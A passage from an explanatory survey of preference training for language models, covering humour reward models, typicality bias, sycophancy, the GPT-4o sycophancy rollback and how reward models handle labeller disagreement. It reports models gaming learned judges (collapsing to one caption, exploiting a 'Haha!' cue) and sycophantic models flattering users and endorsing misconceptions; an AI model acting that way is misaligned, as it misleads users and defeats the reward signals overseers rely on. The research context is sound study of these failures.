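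Lange then looked for the cause. The same training code raised the reward by 26% when captions were rewarded only for exceeding a minimum length, so the algorithm worked. Removing the KL penalty made almost no difference. Raising the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, did change the policy, but the model then gave the same answer to all 44 validation cartoons. In some runs that answer was "sorry", and in another it was "Looks more like an miracle than an miracle". With the humour reward alone, the average score rose from 0.85 to 1.09 as the captions collapsed into a single answer. This is direct evidence of the failure that Zhang and colleagues had hypothesised.

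The surprise reward made things worse. Models trained with it collapsed at a learning rate ten times lower than the model trained on humour alone. Human captions scored as more surprising than the SFT model's, so the measure captured a real difference. But a caption can be surprising without being funny, and Lange concluded that neither reward could measure whether a caption's incongruity made sense in the end.

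The humour judge picked the better caption in about 65% of test pairs, partly by relying on superficial features. It gave lower scores to captions containing an "@" sign, which usually came before a contributor's name, and deleting both raised the score in 70% of cases. For a cartoon of hunters camping on a mammoth's back, people preferred "Pachydermatologists", while the judge gave a higher score to "I prefer it to the spray", a passable skin-doctor joke that has little to do with the mammoth.

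Lange tried to fix the judge by adding empty, repetitive and garbled captions, each with a humour score of zero, to its training data. The judge still scored strings such as "sorry" higher than real captions, and its accuracy on human captions fell from 81% to 62%. Training with PPO or DPO did not produce captions that the judge scored as funnier either. The thesis used small models and one main source of jokes, so a better judge or a stronger policy might give a different result.

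*Comedic Fool's Gold* reports a similar problem with its model of an audience. Adding "Haha!" to a reply typically multiplied the predicted chance of laughter by about 580. Before the final training run, Sam Larson, who wrote the paper, removed laughter from the audience model's input. The overall score of the policy, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, then rose from 0.65 to 0.74, but the humour component rose by only 0.0092, short of the 0.015 target Larson had set in advance. By the paper's scoring formula, that rise in the humour component is roughly an 18% relative increase in the predicted chance of laughter.

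Much of the overall improvement seems to have come from fewer outright failures. Conversations scoring zero fell from 184 to 110 in 1,000. A conversation could score zero because the model had slipped into Chinese characters or put text between asterisks, so the model could avoid a zero without telling better jokes. Two repeat tests of the same model gave humour gains of 0.0148 and 0.0086, also below the target. No people rated the conversations.

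### Stronger models and human audiences

Stronger models have done better with human audiences. In the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Computational Humor*, edited by Miller, Amir and colleagues (2026), Lemmens, Genette and colleagues describe a blind test of celebrity roasts, comic speeches that insult their guest of honour. People rated excerpts from Comedy Central and GPT-4o roasts, and the ratings did not differ significantly. People were also poor at guessing which were which. GPT-4o had been through preference training, but the test did not include a version from before it, so we can't tell from these results how much the training contributed.

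Pretraining a larger model may also make it funnier, though people notice the difference less than automated judges do. In the same workshop proceedings, Agrawal and Mamidi compared jokes by five Qwen3 models with 8 billion to 235 billion parameters. An automated judge ranked the models in order of size. People found no significant difference overall, but preferred the largest model on the themes where they agreed with one another. The jokes' length and order also influenced the automated judge much more than they influenced people. That is a reason for caution about the *HumorGen* results, although Ajayi and Mitra randomised the order.

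The largest recent test with human judges was MWAHAHA, a contest for joke-writing systems that Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues (2026) describe in *SemEval-2026 Task 1*. Systems from 37 teams wrote jokes in English, Spanish and Chinese, or captions for animated images. To discourage memorised jokes, the organisers used prompts such as unusual pairs of words and recent headlines. According to the contest's results page, paid annotators and members of the public chose between pairs of jokes.

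Tikhonov and Ivanov came first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish by selecting jokes without training the models that generated them. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 produced 50 candidates for each prompt, and a judge trained on votes from Humor Arena chose among them. This is best-of-N sampling with much stronger models than Mistral 7B, and the result shows that it can produce jokes people like.

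However, Castro and colleagues also entered Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and inexpensive Google model, with simple prompts. It tied for first in every part of the contest. Some teams used reinforcement learning and others built elaborate systems to generate and rank jokes, but most of the elaborate systems that beat Gemini did so by less than the margin of error. Tikhonov and Ivanov did not report how a random choice from their 50 candidates would have performed, so their success may be due more to the models that wrote the jokes than to the judge that picked them.

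## Why do preference-trained models sound alike and flatter their users?

Preference training can change a model's style in unintended ways. Two common complaints are that models give everyone much the same answer and that they agree with users too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. Both could start with small biases in what labellers choose, but measuring how much preference training contributes requires comparing the same model before and after it.

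### How familiar jokes crowd out the rest

People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to read. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and argue that it makes preference-trained models repeat themselves. They split the reward into two parts:

r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α log π_ref(y|x).

Here r_true is how good the reply really is. The second part uses the reference model's probability for the reply as a measure of how typical it is, and α is the strength of labellers' liking for typical text. (The paper also has a noise term that depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out.)

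The ideal policy multiplies π_ref by exp(r/β). The typicality part of the reward contributes exp((α/β) log π_ref), which is the same as π_ref raised to the power α/β. Combining this with the π_ref already in the formula gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(x,y)/β),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". With no bias, the exponent is 1, and equally good jokes keep their original relative probabilities. Any positive bias pushes the exponent above 1, which makes common jokes more common and rare ones rarer.

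Suppose the reference model knows three equally funny dentist jokes, and that α is 0.5:

| Policy | Exponent | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| β = 0.5 | 2 | 66% | 24% | 11% |
| β = 0.1 | 6 | 95% | 4% | 0.4% |

In this example, labellers would choose A over C only 61% of the time. With a weak KL penalty, that is enough to make C almost disappear.

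To look for the bias in real data, Zhang, Yu and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of replies from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, in which both replies had the same rating for correctness. Raters still found the more typical reply more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which pretrained model was used to measure typicality. These estimates use average probability per token (a word or part of a word), so they can't be used directly in the formula above. Raters may also have had a good reason to prefer the typical reply, since it could be clearer or better organised even when both replies were rated equally correct.

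*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that collecting more comparisons would not remove the bias. A larger sample from the same labellers only gives a more precise estimate of their taste.

### How much variety do models lose?

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues compared training stages in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). They found that RLHF models handled unfamiliar inputs better than SFT models but gave less varied replies.

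Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. They asked for many continuations of the same poems and measured how much the results differed in meaning, on a scale where 0% means no difference. The score fell from 45.4% for the pretrained model to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. SFT removed more variety than DPO did, although DPO roughly halved what remained. Some of the pretrained model's variety may have been text that wandered off the task, and losing that would matter little.

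This before-and-after comparison shows that the preference step narrowed the model's output, but not that typicality bias was the cause. Any reward that scores some poems above others will concentrate the policy on the higher-scoring ones, even if labellers have no particular preference for familiar writing.

Models from different companies also resemble one another. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for 50 replies to each of 100 open-ended requests. On a similarity scale where 1 means practically the same, a model's replies to the same request averaged above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Replies from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a page about wealth and self-help, two Qwen models produced the same nine words.

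These scores can overstate how similar the ideas are, because two replies to the same request share a topic and often a format. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of replies that answered the same request with different ideas, and found that 20% to 32% of the pairs still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain the whole effect. But neither team collected human replies to the same requests, so nobody knows how much more alike the models' replies are than people's would be.

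Schaeffer and colleagues also disputed the claim that metaphors about time fall into two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". They found one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. In their own sample of 750 replies from 15 newer models, 80.5% compared time to a river.

Jiang and colleagues studied only finished models, so their results can't show how much preference training contributed. Companies may have used similar training data, or text written by one another's models.

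### Getting the variety back

Training seems to make unusual replies unlikely without erasing them. In Verbalized Sampling, the prompting method that gave the paper its name, the user asks the model for, say, five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. The most typical response to that request is a list of different jokes, whereas a request for one joke most typically gets the most typical coffee joke. With this method, Tülu scored about 30% for variety after DPO, compared with 10.8% with an ordinary request.

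People also rated jokes from Verbalized Sampling as more varied. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), pairs of jokes averaged 3.01 with Verbalized Sampling and 1.83 with ordinary requests. However, asking for five jokes without probabilities scored 2.93, so most of the benefit came from asking for several jokes at once. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as a plain request for many answers, or slightly worse.

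Developers can also change the training. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several methods from 2025. DivPO selects training examples to preserve rare but good replies. CRPO rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. Spectrum Tuning trains on many different valid answers to the same prompt.

A bonus for rarity counteracts α in the formula. A bonus of exactly −α log π_ref would cancel the bias and return the exponent to 1. A larger bonus would favour replies for being strange, which is easier to achieve than being witty. When Lange rewarded surprise in cartoon captions, people did not find the captions any funnier.

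Preference training doesn't always reduce variety. In the *New Yorker* experiments, DPO on human captions made a small model's captions more varied. The preferred captions came from many people and were probably unlike what the model usually wrote, so making them more likely would have widened its range. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports a similar result for SFT, which could raise or lower a model's variety towards that of the training data. The responses labellers are given to compare may therefore matter as much as how they choose among them.

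### Why agreement can win a comparison

Suppose a user asks whether a joke about the groom's ex-wife belongs in a wedding toast. One reply calls the joke hilarious, and the other advises cutting it. A labeller compares the two replies without seeing how the toast goes at the wedding. If praise is slightly more pleasant to read, labellers will choose it slightly more often.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training enlarges a bias like this. For the optimal policy, sycophancy increases if the average of exp(r/β) is higher for replies that agree with a mistaken user than for replies that correct them. Suppose labellers choose the praise 62% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of half a point. If the reference model praises the joke half the time and β is 0.25, the trained policy will praise it 88% of the time. The same gap has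 less effect when the reference model already strongly favours one reply. If it praises the joke only 1% of the time, the trained policy will praise it 7% of the time.

Because the average is of exponentials, a few flattering replies with extremely high scores can increase sycophancy even when corrections score better on average.

Labellers seem to slightly favour replies that agree with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's data on helpfulness. GPT-4 compared each pair of replies on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or assertive, and a statistical model predicted the labeller's choice from these features. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors, and truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen, but no single feature changed that likelihood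 by more than about six percentage points.

The team then tested the reward model for Claude 2, Anthropic's assistant at the time, on common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception higher than a brief correction 95% of the time. Corrections with an explanation did much better, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. The test was severe because the researchers had picked the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts at each endorsement.

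A later study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), qualifies this account by separating deserved agreement from undeserved in three sets of human comparisons. In Anthropic's data, labellers preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, with a tie in the rest. That gap of 10.6 points was the largest of the three, but labellers often favoured agreement where the user was right.

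Whether people preferred agreeable replies also depended on who was asked and how. When users made unjustified claims about morality or relationships, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, which collected judgements in five countries to study differences in values, labellers slightly favoured the less agreeable reply.

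### When in training does sycophancy appear?

If labellers' bias were the main cause, sycophancy should rise sharply at the preference stage. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) checked this on three open models with three tests. One test measured how often the model responded to requests for personal advice by validating the user, avoiding direct guidance or accepting a questionable account of the situation.

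| Model | Pretrained | After SFT | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Almost all the increase came with SFT. Across all three tests, preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest rise was in how often Tülu agreed with users' opinions, from 84.8% to 92.0%.

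This is strong evidence that the preference stage was not the main source of flattery in these models. Human preferences may still have contributed indirectly, because developers often use replies from existing chatbots as SFT data, and those chatbots may have learned to flatter from their own preference training.

The Claude 2 study also followed one model through reinforcement learning. The model was sycophantic from the start, and during training it became more inclined to praise writing that the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. Best-of-N sampling with the same reward model but a different starting model made repeating the user's mistakes less common. So the same reward model can increase or reduce a sycophantic behaviour, depending on how developers use it.

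Studies disagree partly because they treat different behaviours as one. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. Pretrained models already shifted towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and they shifted more when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable person. But when the user objected to an answer the model had given, pretrained models mostly kept it, while every model with further training gave way more often. Since that training included SFT, often together with preference training, the result doesn't show that preference training alone is responsible.

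Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that pretrained models abandoned correct answers more often than their trained versions. Their test used up to four rounds of increasingly forceful arguments, including citations, so it measured resistance to persuasion as well as to simple objections.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, because of sycophancy. The update, which it finished releasing on 25 April 2025, made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks went wrong.

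The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, changed how the model used memory, and brought in more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably made the problem worse because such ratings can favour agreeable replies.

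Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and chose to trust the users' reaction. The trial was unlikely to catch the problem because, like the new reward, it relied largely on what users liked at the time.

Two days after the release, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the old version. It then added tests for sycophancy, said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a launch, promised to take testers' impressions more seriously, and planned an early trial phase for volunteers. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

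Because OpenAI made several changes at once, outsiders can't tell how much the user ratings contributed. These ratings also differ from ordinary preference data, because a paid labeller usually judges replies to somebody else, while a ChatGPT user who clicks thumbs-up may be rewarding a compliment to themselves.

### What flattery does to users

Controlled experiments suggest that users do reward sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, which they had first described in a 2025 preprint, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that had a sycophantic version and a non-sycophantic one.

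On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained on these ratings would be training its model to be more sycophantic.

Sycophancy can also make people more confident in wrong ideas. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to discover a hidden rule with help from a chatbot. Its default replies increased their confidence without bringing them closer to the answer.

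Most of these experiments involve a single conversation, but *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five studies, one of them lasting three weeks, with 3,075 people in total. Talking over personal problems with a sycophantic chatbot consistently made people feel good at the time, but it did not make them humbler about their opinions or more connected to the people around them.

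Models still flattered users in October 2026, when Bhattacharjee and colleagues published tests of 14 of them. Putting a profile of the user just before the question raised undeserved agreement by about seven percentage points. The increase occurred without further training, so better preference data may not be enough to prevent it.

Replacing human labellers with an AI judge may not solve the problem either. In the same study, a small Llama model learned from an AI judge whose scoring guide emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. The model gave undeserved agreement about three points more often than a copy whose guide played those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to encourage flattery; among values chosen at random, some increased undeserved agreement and others reduced it.

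## What does a reward model learn when labellers disagree?

*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) gives two examples from data that Stiennon and colleagues collected at OpenAI. Twenty-two people compared two summaries of a Reddit post about a road trip, and eleven voted for each. On another pair, about dating a married man, all 22 voters chose the same summary.

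A standard reward model treats a split like the first as noise, even if it comes from lasting differences in taste.

### Why labellers disagree

Some labellers don't pay attention. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) discarded 151 of 972 judgments because of incomplete data, failed attention checks or other odd behaviour. Attentive labellers also change their minds. When ten participants repeated some comparisons three days later, they preferred the same reply only 68% of the time.

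People can resolve other disagreements by discussing them. Gooding and Mansoor write that OpenAI's researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest pairs of summaries and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% after discussion. If a summary leaves out an important fact, most people will change their minds when someone points it out. Discussion may do less for jokes, since explaining one rarely makes it funnier. Labellers may also disagree because the choice is close. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), labellers who went back and forth between two replies at least twice disagreed with others more often.

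*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied the individual votes behind two large datasets that had previously been published only with combined results. In MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs of replies. In HelpSteer2, three to five people judged each of about 12,000. The paper counted a pair as contested if people chose different replies and at least one person had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were contested. People strongly preferred opposite replies in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

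They then read samples of the contested pairs and classified the likely causes. A pair could have more than one.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

When a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one reply was 356 words long and the other was 53. When another user told the model to pretend to be a database server, one reply described the server and the other displayed a command prompt. People also disagreed over two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" because their aesthetic tastes differed.

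Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences, not mistakes. That is plausible, but they inferred the causes from the replies, and a labeller who clicked at random would also seem to prefer the shorter answer about half the time. When three of the researchers independently classified the same pairs, they agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 complete agreement. To show that two people's tastes differ, researchers need many judgments from each.

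### How much taste do people share?

Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, used data of this kind from about 20,000 people who had judged faces, artworks, photographs or jokes. The joke data, in which 11,067 people typically rated 87 jokes each, showed the weakest shared preferences of all the datasets. A joke's average rating predicted individual ratings poorly, with a correlation of 0.34, compared with 0.44 for artworks and 0.59 for the attractiveness of faces.

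Two people with different tastes may give different weight to the same qualities, or they may want opposite things. Among people rating artworks, 28% leaned the opposite way from the population as a whole on the main dimension, which ran from abstract to figurative. For jokes, allowing for opposite tastes improved the predictions only slightly, so perhaps most people like the same things in a joke but to different degrees. However, this test can miss opposite tastes, and Higashi used only one collection of jokes.

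In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English or psychology judged 60 pairs of short stories by recent models. Any two of them preferred the same story 51.9% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The researchers argue that the readers were applying different standards, because six of the seven had an overall preference that closely followed at least one specific quality, such as engagement or authenticity. This is weak evidence, because a reader who picked a story on a whim might then have rated its qualities to match, and nobody repeated the comparisons later to check whether the preferences were stable.

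The same study tried replacing the readers with an AI judge. The judge chose the story by the reasoning model, which is trained to work through problems before answering, in 98.3% of pairs, while people gave those stories 55.2% of their votes. A developer who trained on the judge's verdicts would have data with almost no disagreement, even though the readers still disagreed.

People agree much more about what kind of joke something is. In *D-HUMOR* (2025), trained labellers with detailed guidelines reached substantial agreement on whether a meme was dark humour, with a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.70. But two people who agree that a meme is dark humour can still differ on whether it is funny or offensive.

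### Clear winners on contested pairs

Developers often remove disagreement before training, usually by keeping only the majority's choice. For the creative-writing data in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), three people assessed each pair of texts, and Gemini 3 Flash then merged their comments and resolved the conflicts.

Benchmarks can leave out disagreement too. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, a test of taste in creative writing, including humour. According to *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), it includes a pair only if at least two of three expert judges preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least a point. Even on these pairs, standard reward models chose the preferred text only 52.7% of the time, while reward models that write out their reasoning first reached 81.8%. The higher figure shows a model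 can learn a taste most of the judges shared, but not how well it would do on the pairs the benchmark left out.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of replies that people disagreed about. They trained one model on the averaged ratings in HelpSteer2, which run from 1 to 5. Its scores for the two replies differed by an average of 1.57 points when people agreed which was better, 1.22 when they disagreed, and 1.34 when they had strong preferences in both directions. The gap was nearly as large for strongly contested pairs as for pairs with a clear winner.

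The researchers also tested whether developers could find contested pairs by looking for small score gaps. On a measure where guessing gives 0.5, the standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. Training on every individual vote rather than only the majority's choice made little difference.

This is surprising, because a Bradley-Terry model that learns from every vote should give two replies similar scores when the vote is close. But a reward model mostly scores new replies, which have no votes, using patterns from other pairs. If most labellers like detail, it will probably score the 356-word answer about necklaces far above the 53-word one. Labellers also disagree more when two replies differ greatly in length, so the gap between the model's scores may be largest where labellers are most split.

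Contested pairs can still be useful in training. Gooding and Mansoor trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons. One set had high agreement between labellers, one had low agreement, one had a spread of agreement levels, and one was chosen at random. The model trained on the spread made the best predictions for new pairs, and the model trained on low agreement made the worst. The spread model also matched experts best on whether a summary was coherent and relevant, while high-agreement data worked better for factual consistency. The test pairs were a random mixture, which gave the spread an advantage, but the results are still a reason not to discard every contested pair.

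### From a 60/40 split to a 98/2 split

Suppose that 60 of 100 labellers prefer joke A to joke B, and that the reward model fits their votes perfectly. Training minimises

−60 log σ(d) − 40 log σ(−d),

where d is the gap between the two scores. The minimum comes where σ(d) = 0.6, so that the predicted share of votes for A equals the real share. Solving for d gives ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(1.5), or about 0.41.

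The ideal policy multiplies each joke's starting probability by exp(r/β). If the reference model is equally likely to tell either joke, the odds of A over B in the trained policy are

exp(ln(1.5)/β) = 1.5^(1/β).

With β = 1, the odds remain 1.5 to 1, so the policy keeps the 60/40 split. With β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58 to 1, and the policy outputs joke A 98% of the time.

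Now suppose that users are like the labellers, and that each of them enjoys only the joke they prefer:

| β | Fans of A who hear A | Fans of B who hear B | All users who hear their favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 54% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% | 60% |

Keeping the 60/40 split pleases fewer people on each request, but it spreads the disappointment more evenly. If A and B are two styles of joke, a fan of B who asks for ten jokes will get about four in that style with β = 1, and probably none with β = 0.1.

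Setting β to 1 preserves the split only because the two jokes started out equally likely. If the reference model had told A 80% of the time, the trained policy would tell it 86% of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) proposes training the policy to match the reward model's preferences, at least on questions of opinion. One way is to replace the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probabilities. The ideal policy is then proportional to exp(r), which gives 60/40 from any starting point. But dropping the KL penalty also removes its protection against nonsense that the reward model scores too highly.

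### What if the minority cares more?

A vote doesn't record how much people care. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is US government aid for low-income students. If the chatbot learns to leave it out, its replies get slightly better for most users and much worse for the students who need the money.

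A student's income is hidden context here, meaning something that affects people's choices but is not part of the reward model's input. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there is hidden context, Bradley-Terry training ranks options by a voting rule called the Borda count. An option's Borda count is its average chance of winning a comparison:

Borda(a) = the average, over all other options b, of p(a preferred to b).

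The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model flexible enough to fit any set of scores.

Suppose that two groups of people would rate three jokes out of ten as follows:

| | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 40 people | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Average | 3.6 | 6.6 | 1.4 |

Joke B gives the most satisfaction on average. But if labellers compare only A and B, A wins 60% of the votes and gets the higher score.

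If they also compare both jokes with joke C, the order of A and B in the fitted scores reverses. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others, so its Borda count is 0.6. B wins only 40% against A, but everyone prefers it to C, so its count is 0.7. B's fitted score is now about 0.31 higher than A's, which predicts that B will beat A 58% of the time, when it actually does so 40% of the time.

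In this example, adding C moved the ranking closer to average satisfaction, but it could equally have moved it further away. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that a Borda-like rule may reject an option that beats every other option head to head, as A does here. Labellers could also manipulate the result. If the 60 fans of A claimed to prefer C to B, then B's count would fall to 0.4 and A would come first.

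Real training data won't follow the Borda count exactly, because an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can write an unlimited number of replies, and the ones people compare change as the model changes. But each reply's score still depends partly on which other replies it was compared with.

Pooling votes does less harm when disagreement is random. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if hidden factors add the same kind of random variation to every option, the reward model ranks the options by average satisfaction. Distraction and passing moods may be roughly like this, so with enough data their effects should mostly cancel out. Lasting differences in taste don't cancel out, and no method can always recover average satisfaction from comparisons alone. If the 40 fans of B had rated it 1 out of 10 instead of 9, A would have the higher average, but every vote between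 A and B would be the same.

### Predicting the spread of opinion

A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each reply. In one version, it gives reply A a mean μ_A and a spread σ_A, does the same for B, and learns from each choice of A over B by minimising

−log Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A reply that divides people should end up with a wide spread.

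Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea by mixing two sets of Anthropic data, one in which labellers had judged pairs for helpfulness and one in which they had judged them for harmlessness, without marking which was which. They used jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model give harmful answers, and counted how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one. A standard reward model did so 25.1% of the time. A distributional model did so 13.4% of the time when the researchers ranked replies by the bottom 1% of their predicted scores. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was two points lower. Ranking replies by the distributional model's average score gave 32.1%, so the improvement came from avoiding replies that might score very badly.

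This kind of caution could favour bland jokes. Suppose a divisive joke has a mean score of 1 and a spread of 2, and a bland one has a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.5. Their scores at the bottom 1% are −3.7 and −0.7, so the bland joke ranks higher.

Ordinary differences of opinion are also harder to detect than a mixture of two instructions. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained this type of model on MultiPref, it chose the preferred reply only 53.3% of the time. Training on everyone's votes, including ties and how strongly people felt, raised this to 66.4%, about the same as a standard reward model. Their version would also rank a random contested pair as more divisive than a random uncontested one 61.5% of the time. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) similarly trains AI judges to predict how a group of people would split.

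The method's main drawback is that it requires several votes on each training pair, where InstructGPT usually had one. Developers don't need to know who cast them, so the method adds little privacy risk. But it only describes the disagreement, so developers still have to decide which joke the model should tell.

### Training for the worst-served group

Max-min training gives priority to whichever group the policy serves worst. Its objective is to find the policy π that maximises

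min over groups u of [expected r_u] − β × KL(π ‖ reference model),

where r_u is a reward model for group u. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, find the groups from the votes. They start with several reward models and assign each labeller to the one that best predicts that person's choices. Each model then trains on the votes of its own labellers, and the process repeats until the groups settle. During policy training, each update aims to raise the score of the group that is currently worst off.

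In their first experiment, 80% of the comparisons favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Ordinary RLHF taught GPT-2 to write positive but long reviews, while max-min training made them both positive and short. A review can easily be both, but in the 60/40 example no joke pleases everyone. If each person's favourite is worth the same, max-min training with no KL penalty would make the model tell each joke half the time, so only 50% of users would hear their favourite.

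A larger experiment used GPT-4 to simulate labellers from groups with different preferences. When two groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted one group's choices with 70.4% accuracy. Accuracy for that group fell to 48.8% when the other group was twice as large, and to 42.0% when it was ten times as large. Accuracy for the larger group stayed above 71%.

The team then trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Tülu 2, and had GPT-4 compare its replies with those of the original model. With a single reward and a ten-to-one majority, the trained model won 55.1% of comparisons by the majority's standards and 45.1% by the minority's. Max-min training raised these figures to 57.5% and 60.0%. The test had only 50 prompts, but the minority also did better in two similar experiments. GPT-4 both simulated the labellers and judged the replies, so the results are not yet evidence about real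 people.

Real tastes may not fall into neat groups. In Higashi's study, raters' preferences for artworks formed a continuous range with no gap between camps. Max-min training also needs a way to put different people's scores on the same scale, and the votes don't provide one. Adding ten points to all of one group's scores would not change how well they fit its votes, but it could change which group looks worst off.

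A small group that dislikes almost everything could also control the training. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) warn that training for the worst case when a reward model might be wrong often gives mediocre results everywhere, so they combine the worst case with ordinary performance. A similar compromise could work for groups of people, although someone would have to choose the weights. The method also needs several comparisons from each labeller and a record of which ones came from the same person.

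### Learning each person's taste

Developers can avoid the compromise by learning a separate reward for each user. A common approach is to write it as

r_u(x,y) = w_u · φ(x,y),

where φ(x,y) is a list of features that everyone shares and w_u is the weight that person u gives to each feature. Training finds the features and weights that best predict everyone's choices, usually with the same Bradley-Terry loss as before. For a new user, the model estimates only the weights. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes using such a reward either to train a policy or to pick the best of N samples. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) splits each person's reward into a part that the whole population shares and a part that is individual.

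A model can learn something about a person's taste from as few as 20 ratings. For artworks, 20 ratings from a person raised the correlation between the predictions of Higashi's model and that person's other ratings by 0.09, and 100 ratings raised it from 0.43 to 0.55. For faces, 20 ratings raised it from 0.59 to 0.62. Information about the individual also improved predictions for jokes. Higashi did not train a language model on these predictions, so the study doesn't show whether doing so would make a chatbot funnier.

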